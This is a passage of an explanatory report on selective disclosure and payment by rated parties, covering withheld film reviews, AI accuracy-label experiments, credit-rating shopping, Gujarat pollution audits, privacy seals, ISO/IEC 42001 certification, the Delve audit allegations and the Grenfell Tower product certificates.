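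The result depends on feedback, as receivers were too trusting when they did not repeatedly learn what senders had hidden. *Failure of unravelling theory* (Lane and Zhou, 2022) reviews several other laboratory studies in which senders hid mediocre results and receivers were too lenient about it. It also describes two experimental asset markets, from 1989 and 1991, in which both sides began far from the unravelling prediction and moved towards it with repeated play. People can evidently learn to infer what silence means, but a patient choosing a hospital does not get dozens of rounds of practice.

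Two recent experiments give conflicting evidence on how well people adjust to their circumstances. In *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) varied how much buyers knew about the pool of results a seller could choose from. Buyers adapted quite effectively to the added uncertainty and, if anything, became more sceptical. The researchers conclude that naivety may be less common than earlier work implied, at least where the situation prompts buyers to look harder.

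In the experiment in *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026), receivers saw a public signal correlated with the sender's private information. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers judged their silence more generously. Receivers could even end up less informed than without the signal. The loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, strong enough for the signal to shift people's beliefs but too weak for it to replace the missing result. A good general reputation is a similar signal and could protect a well-known company that hides a poor test result, although the experiment did not involve real brands.

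### Films that critics don't see

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release but sometimes withhold a weak one, which the trade calls a cold opening. Sceptical filmgoers should infer that a withheld film is poor. But *To Review or Not to Review* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) compared films in a set of 1,303 wide American releases and found that cold opening was associated with 10 to 30 per cent more domestic revenue.

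*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), by the same economists, gives more detail. It covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld about a tenth of them from critics, who eventually rated those films about 32 points lower than the others on a percentile scale from 0 to 100. The revenue comparison controlled for those ratings, as well as for budget, advertising, stars and genre. Filmgoers also rated the withheld films lower than the critics' scores would predict, as disappointed customers might.

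Two models of filmgoers were then fitted to the data. The first, in which everybody draws the correct inference from silence, could not produce the extra revenue. The second, in which some people stop after a step or two of the unravelling argument, fitted better.

This evidence is limited because studios choose which films to withhold, and they may pick those that would have sold well anyway, such as horror films with a loyal audience. Brown and colleagues warn against reading the premium as cause and effect, and add that withholding an acclaimed film would probably not increase its earnings. The premium was statistically clear only from 2006 to 2009. Studios withheld about 18 per cent of films in those years, up from about 6 per cent earlier, which might mean that they were slowly learning how little filmgoers minded. Even 18 per cent is far below the naive-reader model's prediction that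 studios would withhold about half their films if every filmgoer assumed a withheld film was average.

### How people read labels on AI systems

Another difficulty with AI labels is that a label may be accurate about one quality but omit the one that matters. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time. Poor ones were right only 15 per cent of the time because of flaws in their training data, yet one in three of them had a high accuracy score from outside testing.

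Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy score, but not the quality of its data. Much like a badge, the score accurately reported test performance, and its usefulness depended on the rest of the market. The last column below shows the accuracy a participant could expect from picking any system with a high score.

| Poor systems among the ten | Systems with a high score | Poor systems among those | Expected accuracy |
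|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 81% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 65% |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time, so a high score was worth following in the two better markets but not in the worst one.

The scores did help people choose. Compared with participants who saw only names, those who saw scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten in the best market and 0.8 more in the middle one. In the worst market, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

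But the scores did not change how often people used the systems. Across both groups, participants handed over about 60 per cent of decisions in the best market, 48 per cent in the middle one and 33 per cent in the worst, where they should have handed over almost none. Those who could see the scores could have worked this out. Six of the ten systems had low scores, and since a third of poor systems scored high, this implied that three more poor systems had high scores. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, but their estimates of how many systems were poor didn't improve much.

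People who saw the label handed over as many decisions as people who didn't, so the label neither caused this overuse nor reduced it. Another 30 participants in the worst market saw both accuracy and data quality, and they got about three more answers in ten right than people who saw only names. They still used AI for only 58 per cent of decisions, although they could identify the one good system with certainty.

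The experiment was unrealistic in two ways that matter for badges. The poor systems did worse than a coin toss, and a real product that bad would be unlikely to keep its customers for long. The score also came without a certifier's name, so the experiment did not measure how much more people trust a system because a respected organisation has approved it.

It is easier to study with ordinary goods whether people judge a whole product by a narrow label. *Consumer Preference for Products with Non-evaluable Label Claims* (Yu, 2022) reports five pre-registered studies in which people judged a product more favourably when its label gave a figure relevant to quality, even if they could not tell whether the figure was good. Yu suggests that they assumed anything a company discloses must be good. If so, a badge for one kind of AI safety test could improve a buyer's opinion of the product even if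 the buyer did not know what the test measured. The same assumption would make a missing badge count against a product, but only when buyers could compare it with a rival that had one.

### Do expert buyers ask for the missing result?

Unlike a filmgoer, a company that buys software for thousands of employees can ask the seller for the missing report and refuse to sign until it arrives. The display fee doesn't explain a seller's refusal to provide the report, so a refusal looks much worse than a missing logo. Corporate purchasers also buy repeatedly, which gives them some of the practice that made laboratory players more sceptical. If they behave this way, naive readers are mainly a problem in consumer markets.

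Recruiters are expert readers of this kind, and Lane and Zhou tested them in a field experiment. They sent 12,301 applications from 22 fictional recent British graduates to real job advertisements between May 2019 and September 2021. Each CV listed one of the four British degree classes or showed only that the applicant had graduated. Each employer received a randomly assigned version, so the experiment avoids the selection problem in the film studies.

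| Degree class on the CV | Positive replies |
|---|---|
| First | 15.0% |
| Upper second | 13.1% |
| Not stated | 12.6% |
| Lower second | 11.3% |
| Third | 10.3% |

Recruiters treated a missing degree class as something between an upper and a lower second, whereas the unravelling argument predicts they would treat it as a third. A graduate with a third who left it off the CV could expect about 23 more positive replies per thousand applications than if they had listed it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Lane and Zhou also checked whether screening software letting incomplete CVs through could explain the result, and found that it did not.

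The experiment weakens the case for expert buyers less than it seems to. Lane and Zhou counted any invitation to talk further as a positive reply, including an email with questions for the applicant, so a recruiter who noticed the missing grade and wrote to ask about it would have counted as responding positively. Inviting someone to an interview also commits an employer to little, and Lane and Zhou expect that employers would ask for proof of the degree before the job began. The recruiters may have been waiting until later in the hiring process to question the missing grade. The study also excluded every advertisement that demanded a minimum degree class, which removed the employers who cared most about grades.

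Asking works only if the buyer knows what to ask for. *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies* (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2022) models a market in which some buyers don't know that a product could have a certain defect, and others know about the defect but can't judge how bad it is. A corporate purchasing team may well have the expertise to judge a safety report, but it can still fail to request one if it has never heard of the test or doesn't know that the developer ran the test three times and advertised the best result.

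## Does payment by the rated party bend the grade?

An evaluator that grades its clients too generously misleads people even if it publishes every result. To detect this bias, researchers need another measure of what the grade should have been, and they have had one for credit ratings, pollution audits and website privacy seals. The rated party pays in all three cases, but on different terms.

### Shopping for a credit rating

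A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and AAA is its top grade. Investors used to pay for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

By the 2000s the agencies were also rating securities built from pools of mortgages. As with bonds, the bank arranging a deal could see a preliminary rating before committing itself. If it disliked the rating, it could argue with the analysts or go to another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reports that the bank could also keep an unwanted rating secret by paying a small fee to break the contract. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) quotes Brian Clarkson, a former president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added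 that investors didn't know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it.

Shopping for ratings raises the published ratings even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assumed honest agencies and asked why payment by issuers, which dated from the 1970s, began to inflate ratings only decades later. They argued that the assets had become more complex, so honest opinions about them differed more.

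Suppose a bond deserves a score of 100 and each of two agencies is equally likely, independently, to score it 2 points too high or 2 points too low. An issuer that publishes only the better score will publish a high one three times out of four, so the published scores average 101. If the bond is harder to judge and the errors are 10 points, they average 105, although neither agency has relaxed its standards. Investors who know that issuers pick the better score can subtract the excess, but those who trust the published score will pay too much.

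### When a false rating pays

In addition to selective display, a model by Bolton and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2012) allows the agency to lie. The agency examines an investment and offers the issuer a report that calls it good or bad. The issuer pays the rating fee only if it publishes the report, and no issuer would pay for a bad one. An agency that finds a bad investment can therefore call it bad and lose the fee, or call it good and collect the fee. If the investment then defaults, investors learn that the agency lied and ignore its ratings from then on.

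Suppose the agency's findings are right 90 per cent of the time, bad investments default 20 per cent of the time, and the agency's future business is worth $10 million. A lie then has an 18 per cent chance of exposure and costs $1.8 million on average, so the agency will lie for any fee above that.

An issuer will pay more for a false rating when more investors are naive. Naive investors believe the rating, while sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore an agency that calls everything good. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more rating inflation in booms, when investors check less and agencies run less risk of being caught.

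Competition has mixed effects in the model. A second agency reduces what each can charge for a false rating, but each probably has less future business to lose, and the issuer has another agency to try for a favorable rating. For a given level of honesty, investors can be worse off with two agencies than with one.

In this model, agencies rate honestly if they are paid an upfront fee whatever the result. The fee doesn't stop issuers from hiding poor ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would add a ban on ratings shopping. They also warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to do careful work.

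### What happened when issuers began to pay

Moody's and S&P switched to charging issuers at different times, which allows a direct comparison of the two payment models. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 that both agencies rated. Until July 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That was worth roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

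When issuers became S&P's customers, its ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that issuers gained bargaining power from the change.

But higher ratings are not necessarily worse. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) argues that contracts between agencies and issuers can usefully tie the two together. He found that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones, which would make S&P's higher ratings better informed. The two findings are compatible, since agencies might have learned more about all their clients and still favoured the most lucrative. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P with Moody's, which already charged issuers. This shows that ratings rose with the change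 of payer, but it can't show that the new ratings were too high.

It is easier to show that the ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were too high. CDOs pool debts and divide the claims on them into layers by order of repayment. Griffin and colleagues found that AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had merely shopped among honest agencies, the layers with two ratings should have been safer, because a single rating may mean that the issuer hid another.

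They then examined 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. When Moody's model allowed 10 per cent more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P typically allowed about 7 per cent more than its own model supported. Moody's adjusted by less, about 3.5 per cent, when S&P's assumptions about the underlying debts were more lenient. Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, whereas the adjusted CDOs should have held up better if the analysts had good reasons that their models missed. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, meaning that an agency relaxes its own standards to keep business. Shopping may have occurred too, and they cite a study of other asset-backed securities in which those with a single rating did worse.

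Both agencies in the CDO study charged issuers throughout, so the study shows how competition for clients distorted ratings but doesn't test whether ratings would have been more accurate if someone else had paid. Investors can also be biased, since an investor who already owns a bond may prefer a high rating for it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured their investor clients' interests, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

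Shopping and catering may also need different remedies. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) examines 12,469 layers of European asset-backed securities issued from 1998 to 2018. Investors treated identical ratings from every agency as a sign of risk until the European Union tightened its rules on rating agencies. Signs of shopping remained afterwards. The financial crisis could have caused part of the change in investors' behavior, and prices show only what investors suspected.

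### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The credit-rating studies compare markets that changed for many reasons at once. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

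The system's safeguards let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports and barred any audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

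1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

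Near the end, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. The results for particulates, a major air pollutant, show how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of plants with readings just under the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
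| Plants under the reform | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the particulate limit, while re-checks found 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The reform reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the plants in the reform, so the improvement did not come from attracting better firms.

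The reform also led plants to pollute less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the comparison plants, mainly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above them. A few very dirty comparison plants also increased the estimated effect. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, although they believe the extreme readings were genuine.

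The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because all three began together. Duflo and colleagues found that pollution reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the fourth part, accuracy pay, began, with no such jump elsewhere. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but they did not randomise it. Tentative evidence also suggests that re-checks help, since auditors at plants under the old rules reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients.

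Higher pay alone probably achieved little, since an unsupervised auditor could have pocketed the extra money. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts also depended on one another. If auditors had been paid from a pool but not randomly assigned, for example, a plant could still have shopped for a lenient one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the package works, but only weak evidence that a central fund would work alone.

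### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

The Gujarat plants bought a report for a regulator, whereas TRUSTe, an American certifier, sold websites a privacy seal to show the public. Applicants paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, which Microsoft and eBay displayed. BBBOnLine, a competing programme linked to the Better Business Bureau, charged up to $7,000 for its own.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) compared sites with and without the seals among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman served. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs a site offered, scanned for spyware, and looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman classed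 a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests.

| Sites | Number checked | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference persisted when Edelman looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, and when he allowed for popularity and type of site, so it probably wasn't just that certified sites had more features that could fail a test.

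SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged sites by different criteria. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could fail Edelman's test without breaking them. A single registrant at one certified site, which offered free gifts, received 485 emails a week from the site or from others to whom it had passed the address. Edelman defends the test on the grounds that people take such a seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first.

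There are two possible causes, and they can reinforce each other. The first is lax standards. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. The second is that dubious firms have more need of a seal. Microsoft can win customers without one, but an unknown site that sells its users' addresses may not be able to. If 1 per cent of good sites and 2 per cent of bad sites apply, and all of them pass, bad sites will be almost twice as common among sites with a seal as in the whole market. Strict standards would prevent this by turning the bad applicants away.

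The fees may explain some of the laxity. As Edelman pointed out in 2006, a certifier paid per certificate gets nothing for a rejection. But the fees don't explain why weak firms want seals more than strong ones do, and weak firms might want free seals even more. The study therefore can't show how much of TRUSTe's problem came from its fees.

### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

BBBOnLine also took money from the sites it certified but appears to have stayed stricter. It investigated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its sites did better than average in Edelman's data, although with only three failures the difference could be due to chance. But its strictness limited its growth. It had a backlog of applications and issued only 631 privacy certificates before closing the programme to new applicants.

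Evaluators' broader defence is that people would ignore awards they thought were for sale, leaving winners no reason to buy a licence. S&P made a similar argument to regulators in 2002, saying that its ratings business depended wholly on the market's confidence. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, supports this view with a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound. The paper attributes distorted ratings more to regulation than to who pays. When rules let a bank hold less capital against highly rated bonds, the bank has a reason to want a high rating even if it is wrong. Patients have no such reason to want an undeserved A for their hospital.

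Reputation can keep graders accurate only if users find out about bad grades, which may take time. Edelman classed TRUSTe's past members by their later conduct. The untrustworthy share rose from 2.2 per cent in January 1999 to 3.4 per cent in January 2006, yet hundreds of firms kept renewing. Respectable early members may have given the seal a good name that later ones exploited. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this had not made the market's reports reliable. The threat of losing users is probably strongest where outsiders can quickly check a grade. Car owners notice when a supposedly dependable model keeps breaking down, but a hospital's patients can't easily tell whether its death rate is unusually high.

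### How closely do these cases resemble a display fee?

All three cases involve money from the rated party, but none has quite the same terms as a hospital badge or a car award.

| Setting | In common with a display fee | Different from a display fee |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | The agency earned its fee only if the issuer published the rating | The issuer could argue before the rating was final and keep a bad one secret |
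| Gujarat audits | The auditor depended on money from the rated party | The plant chose its auditor, and the law required the audit |
| TRUSTe seals | Companies paid to show a sign of quality to the public | The fee also covered certification, and TRUSTe judged only those who applied |

The timing of payment matters most. A bank could threaten to take its deal elsewhere while the analysts were still deciding the rating, and a Gujarat plant could replace its auditor. A hospital has no such leverage over Leapfrog, which settles the grade before it sells the logo. Leapfrog could favour paying hospitals only in a later year's grade or in the standards it chooses for everyone.

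The number of customers matters too. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 banks brought in 80 per cent of the business, so a rating agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of money. Leapfrog can sell licences to hundreds of hospitals and would lose little if one left. JD Power is closer to the rating agencies, because it sells data to a small number of carmakers year after year.

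None of these studies tests whether companies that buy display licences later get better grades from the same evaluator. The Florida ruling against Leapfrog doesn't settle this either, because it concerned hospitals that skipped the survey, and a hospital can complete the survey without buying a licence. Since only A hospitals can buy a licence, it would be fairer to compare the later grades of buyers and non-buyers that earned an A in the same year than to compare all buyers with all other hospitals. Medicare's data could then show whether any difference in grades reflected a difference in care, much as the re-checks did in Gujarat.

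## What does an ISO-style certificate show, and who pays for it?

A company that applies for an ISO certificate pays for the audit whether it passes or fails. If it passes, it can usually advertise the certificate without paying a separate display fee. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the standards, often with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but does not audit companies. Citation ISO Certification, a British certifier, therefore forbids its clients to use ISO's logo or imply that ISO has endorsed them (*CIC Certification Representation Policy*, 2023).

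Leapfrog writes its own criteria, grades the hospitals and sells the logo. ISO-style certification splits this work among several organisations.

| Task | Who does it | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Committees of ISO and the IEC | National members and buyers of the text |
| Audit the applicant and grant the certificate | A certifier, such as BSI in Britain | The applicant |
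| Check that the certifier is competent and impartial (accreditation) | An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States | The certifier |
| Advertise the certificate | The certified company | The certified company |

To certify a management system, the certifier reads the applicant's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. If the auditor finds a serious gap, the company must close it before receiving the certificate. Most applicants who persist can therefore pass, and the certificate doesn't show how many problems the auditor found on the first visit. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

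### Where the incentive to please remains

A certifier that charges for the audit gets paid even if it turns the applicant down, which removes the most obvious temptation to pass unqualified applicants. But the applicant chooses the certifier and can replace it. Suppose a certifier charges $20,000 for the first audit and $8,000 for each of two later surveillance audits. An applicant that fails and leaves pays $20,000, while one that passes and stays pays $36,000 and may renew after three years. A strict certifier loses this later income only if the applicant would rather find a more lenient certifier than fix the problem.

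ISO/IEC 17021-1, ISO's general standard for certifiers of management systems, describes the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality. The usual safeguard is to keep certifiers out of other business with the same client. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO's standard for certifiers of AI management systems, bars them from advising those clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also can't carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. A certifier bound by these rules doesn't assess its own work and, unlike Healthgrades, has no consulting contract to protect, but the client can still hire a different certifier for its next audit.

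Factory audits suggest that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and also when the same auditor had visited before. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, so the study supports this conclusion less strongly than the Gujarat experiment does.

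Accreditation is supposed to catch lenient certifiers. The accreditation body reads a certifier's files, watches some of its audits and can suspend its accreditation. The certifier pays the accreditation body for this, which creates a milder form of the same conflict of interest. Britain has only one national accreditation body, UKAS, and a British certifier can't easily switch to another. In most markets, however, a certifier can work without accreditation, and its certificates may look much like accredited ones.

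### What an auditor examines under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) defines an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation handles its AI. The company decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, testing and incident reporting, and a company can leave some out if it justifies this in writing.

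An auditor might ask a developer whether it has set criteria for releasing a model, whether it kept records of the tests, and who decided what to do about a failure. The auditor doesn't normally test the model, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no minimum score for models. Suppose one developer refuses to release a model that gives dangerous instructions in more than one in 10,000 attempts, and another allows up to one in 100. Both could earn the certificate if they justified their limits, ran their tests and kept the records.

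The certificate still gives some indirect evidence. A developer that never tests its models, or can't say who is responsible for them, should find it hard to pass. How hard depends on the auditor. ISO published its rules for these auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, when some AI companies already held certificates. The rules supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements specific to AI. Under the final draft, the audit team must know about AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business, and the length of the audit depends on how many of the client's staff work on AI systems. The draft also requires certifiers to have insurance or another way of paying for damage. According to a note in the draft, this cover "is not product liability" and is limited to breaches of organisational duties that result from non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification.

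To grant a product certificate, a certifier tests or inspects the product against a specification and often checks the factory as well. BSI certifies both products and management systems, but reserves a separate logo, the Kitemark, for products. Its guide for clients lists carbon monoxide alarms as an example (BSI, 2021). A Kitemark on an alarm shows that this type of alarm met the standard for alarms, whereas an ISO 9001 certificate, which covers quality management, shows only that the manufacturer has an orderly way of running its business.

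AI products can be certified too. ISO notes that a certifier of AI products can reuse the results of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but that other standards cover product certificates and marks. Some newer private schemes, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents, include tests of the product itself.

### Where a company may show the mark

Buyers could easily mistake a management-system certificate for a product certificate, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 restricts how companies advertise it. Clause 8.3.1 prohibits putting the certification mark on a product, its packaging, or anywhere else that readers might take it to mean the product conforms to a standard. The mark and the words beside it must leave no doubt about what the certifier has certified.

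Certifiers pass these restrictions on to their clients. NQA extends the ban to laboratory test reports, where the logo could make a test of the product look certified. India's national standards body, BIS (2020), allows the mark in advertising pamphlets and, only with an explanatory statement, on large shipping boxes, but never on the product. BSI gives clients wording to use in text, such as "ISO 9001 certified by BSI" followed by the certificate number, and asks them to make clear that the certificate covers the management system and not the product.

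These rules suit packaged goods better than AI models, which have no packaging and are often advertised on the same web page where customers use them. A logo at the foot of that page could count as an advertisement for the company, which the rules allow, or as a mark on the product, which they prohibit.

### How three AI companies announced their certificates

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025 under the headline *Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI*. In the text, Anthropic described the certificate more exactly, as one for its AI management system, and named the certifier, Schellman, and the accreditation body, ANAB.

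Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had announced its own certification in November 2024. AWS put the words "Artificial Intelligence Management System" in the headline but described the certification as covering AI services and listed four, including Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers use models from several developers. Microsoft went further in July 2025, attributing the certification to the products themselves in the headline *Microsoft Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certification*.

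Naming products is useful because a company can limit its certificate to part of its business, and customers need to know which part. But a reader who doesn't know that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard could easily conclude that an auditor had tested Security Copilot and found it safe. "Microsoft's management system for Security Copilot is certified" would give the same information without encouraging that conclusion. None of the three announcements has a false headline, and the restriction on marks applies less clearly to a headline than to a logo. Still, Yu's experiments with product labels suggest that the wording matters.

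### The allegations against Delve

In the United States, large companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of the seller's security controls. The accountant Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that only a licensed firm can issue one. Accounting firms review one another under a programme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), rather than being checked by an accreditation body.

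Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits and for ISO 27001, the ISO standard for information security. In March 2026 a client using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve*, an exposé based partly on a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions for them, and that more than 99 per cent of its recent clients had gone through two audit firms, which signed what they received. Chio, who runs another software company, said that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the conclusions were allegedly written before the end of the period in which the auditor was supposed to observe the controls at work.

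According to DeepDelver, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once the client mentioned a competitor. The lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. If the full $6,000 had gone to the testers, with nothing spent on the software or the two audits, they would have been paid $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company never received the test, but the public "trust page" that Delve hosted for it listed one. The page was available, with security measures already listed, before the company had done any work.

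The client was partly responsible. DeepDelver admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them, and that the trust page helped it close deals. A client that wants a report mainly to satisfy its customers has little reason to complain about an easy audit.

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that clients can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. The company attributes the similar wording to standard templates and describes the ready-made board minutes as starting points for clients to edit. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve,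 removed the company from its directory. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, the chief executive had conceded by early April that Delve grew too fast and fell short. By then, the company was dropping some audit firms and offering clients free new audits.

Even the arrangement that Delve describes gives auditors a strong reason to be lenient. An auditor can survive losing one client, but an auditor in the network of a platform with 1,700 customers could lose hundreds of future audits if it became known as strict. The platform promises its customers speed, and it has the same power over the auditor that a large bank had over a credit rating agency.

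The profession has responded without ruling on the case. An AICPA notice promised action against members if the auditors proved to be unlicensed, outside the review programme or below professional standards, according to Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. In May, the AICPA told reviewers to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 reports, often about five, instead of relying on one. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says that reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. The guidance names no company, and in May Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still called the claims about Delve allegations.

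Under the AICPA's distinction, an investigator would have to show that auditors reported identical tests and sample sizes for clients with different risks. Identical descriptions of controls wouldn't be enough, even across hundreds of reports, because they could innocently come from a template. A customer can't compare reports across clients, because it receives one confidential report from one supplier, and a single copied report looks much like an original. Reviewers can, but AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review only once every three years.

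### Certificates for the materials on Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the makers of the cladding and insulation had misled the market for years. They relied on product tests and certificates. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers an organization's management system, these certificates covered the product itself, but the manufacturers controlled which evidence the certifiers and customers saw.

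| Product and maker | What the tests showed | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Reynobond 55 PE cladding, Arconic | The panels burned far more dangerously when folded into "cassettes" than when riveted flat | Withheld the cassette results from the certifier |
| K15 insulation, Kingspan | One complete wall passed a large fire test in 2005, but walls with a later version of K15 failed badly in 2007 and 2008 | Kept selling K15 for tall buildings in general on the strength of the 2005 test |
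| RS5000 insulation, Celotex | A wall failed in early 2014, and a second passed after Celotex added fire-resistant boards | Left the boards out of its marketing |

Kingspan is a clear example of selective display. It advertised the 2005 result, which was real but applied only to the wall in the test, without disclosing the later failures. Celotex went further than selective display, because its customers could not know that the wall they were buying differed from the one that passed. Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product or misled any certifier.

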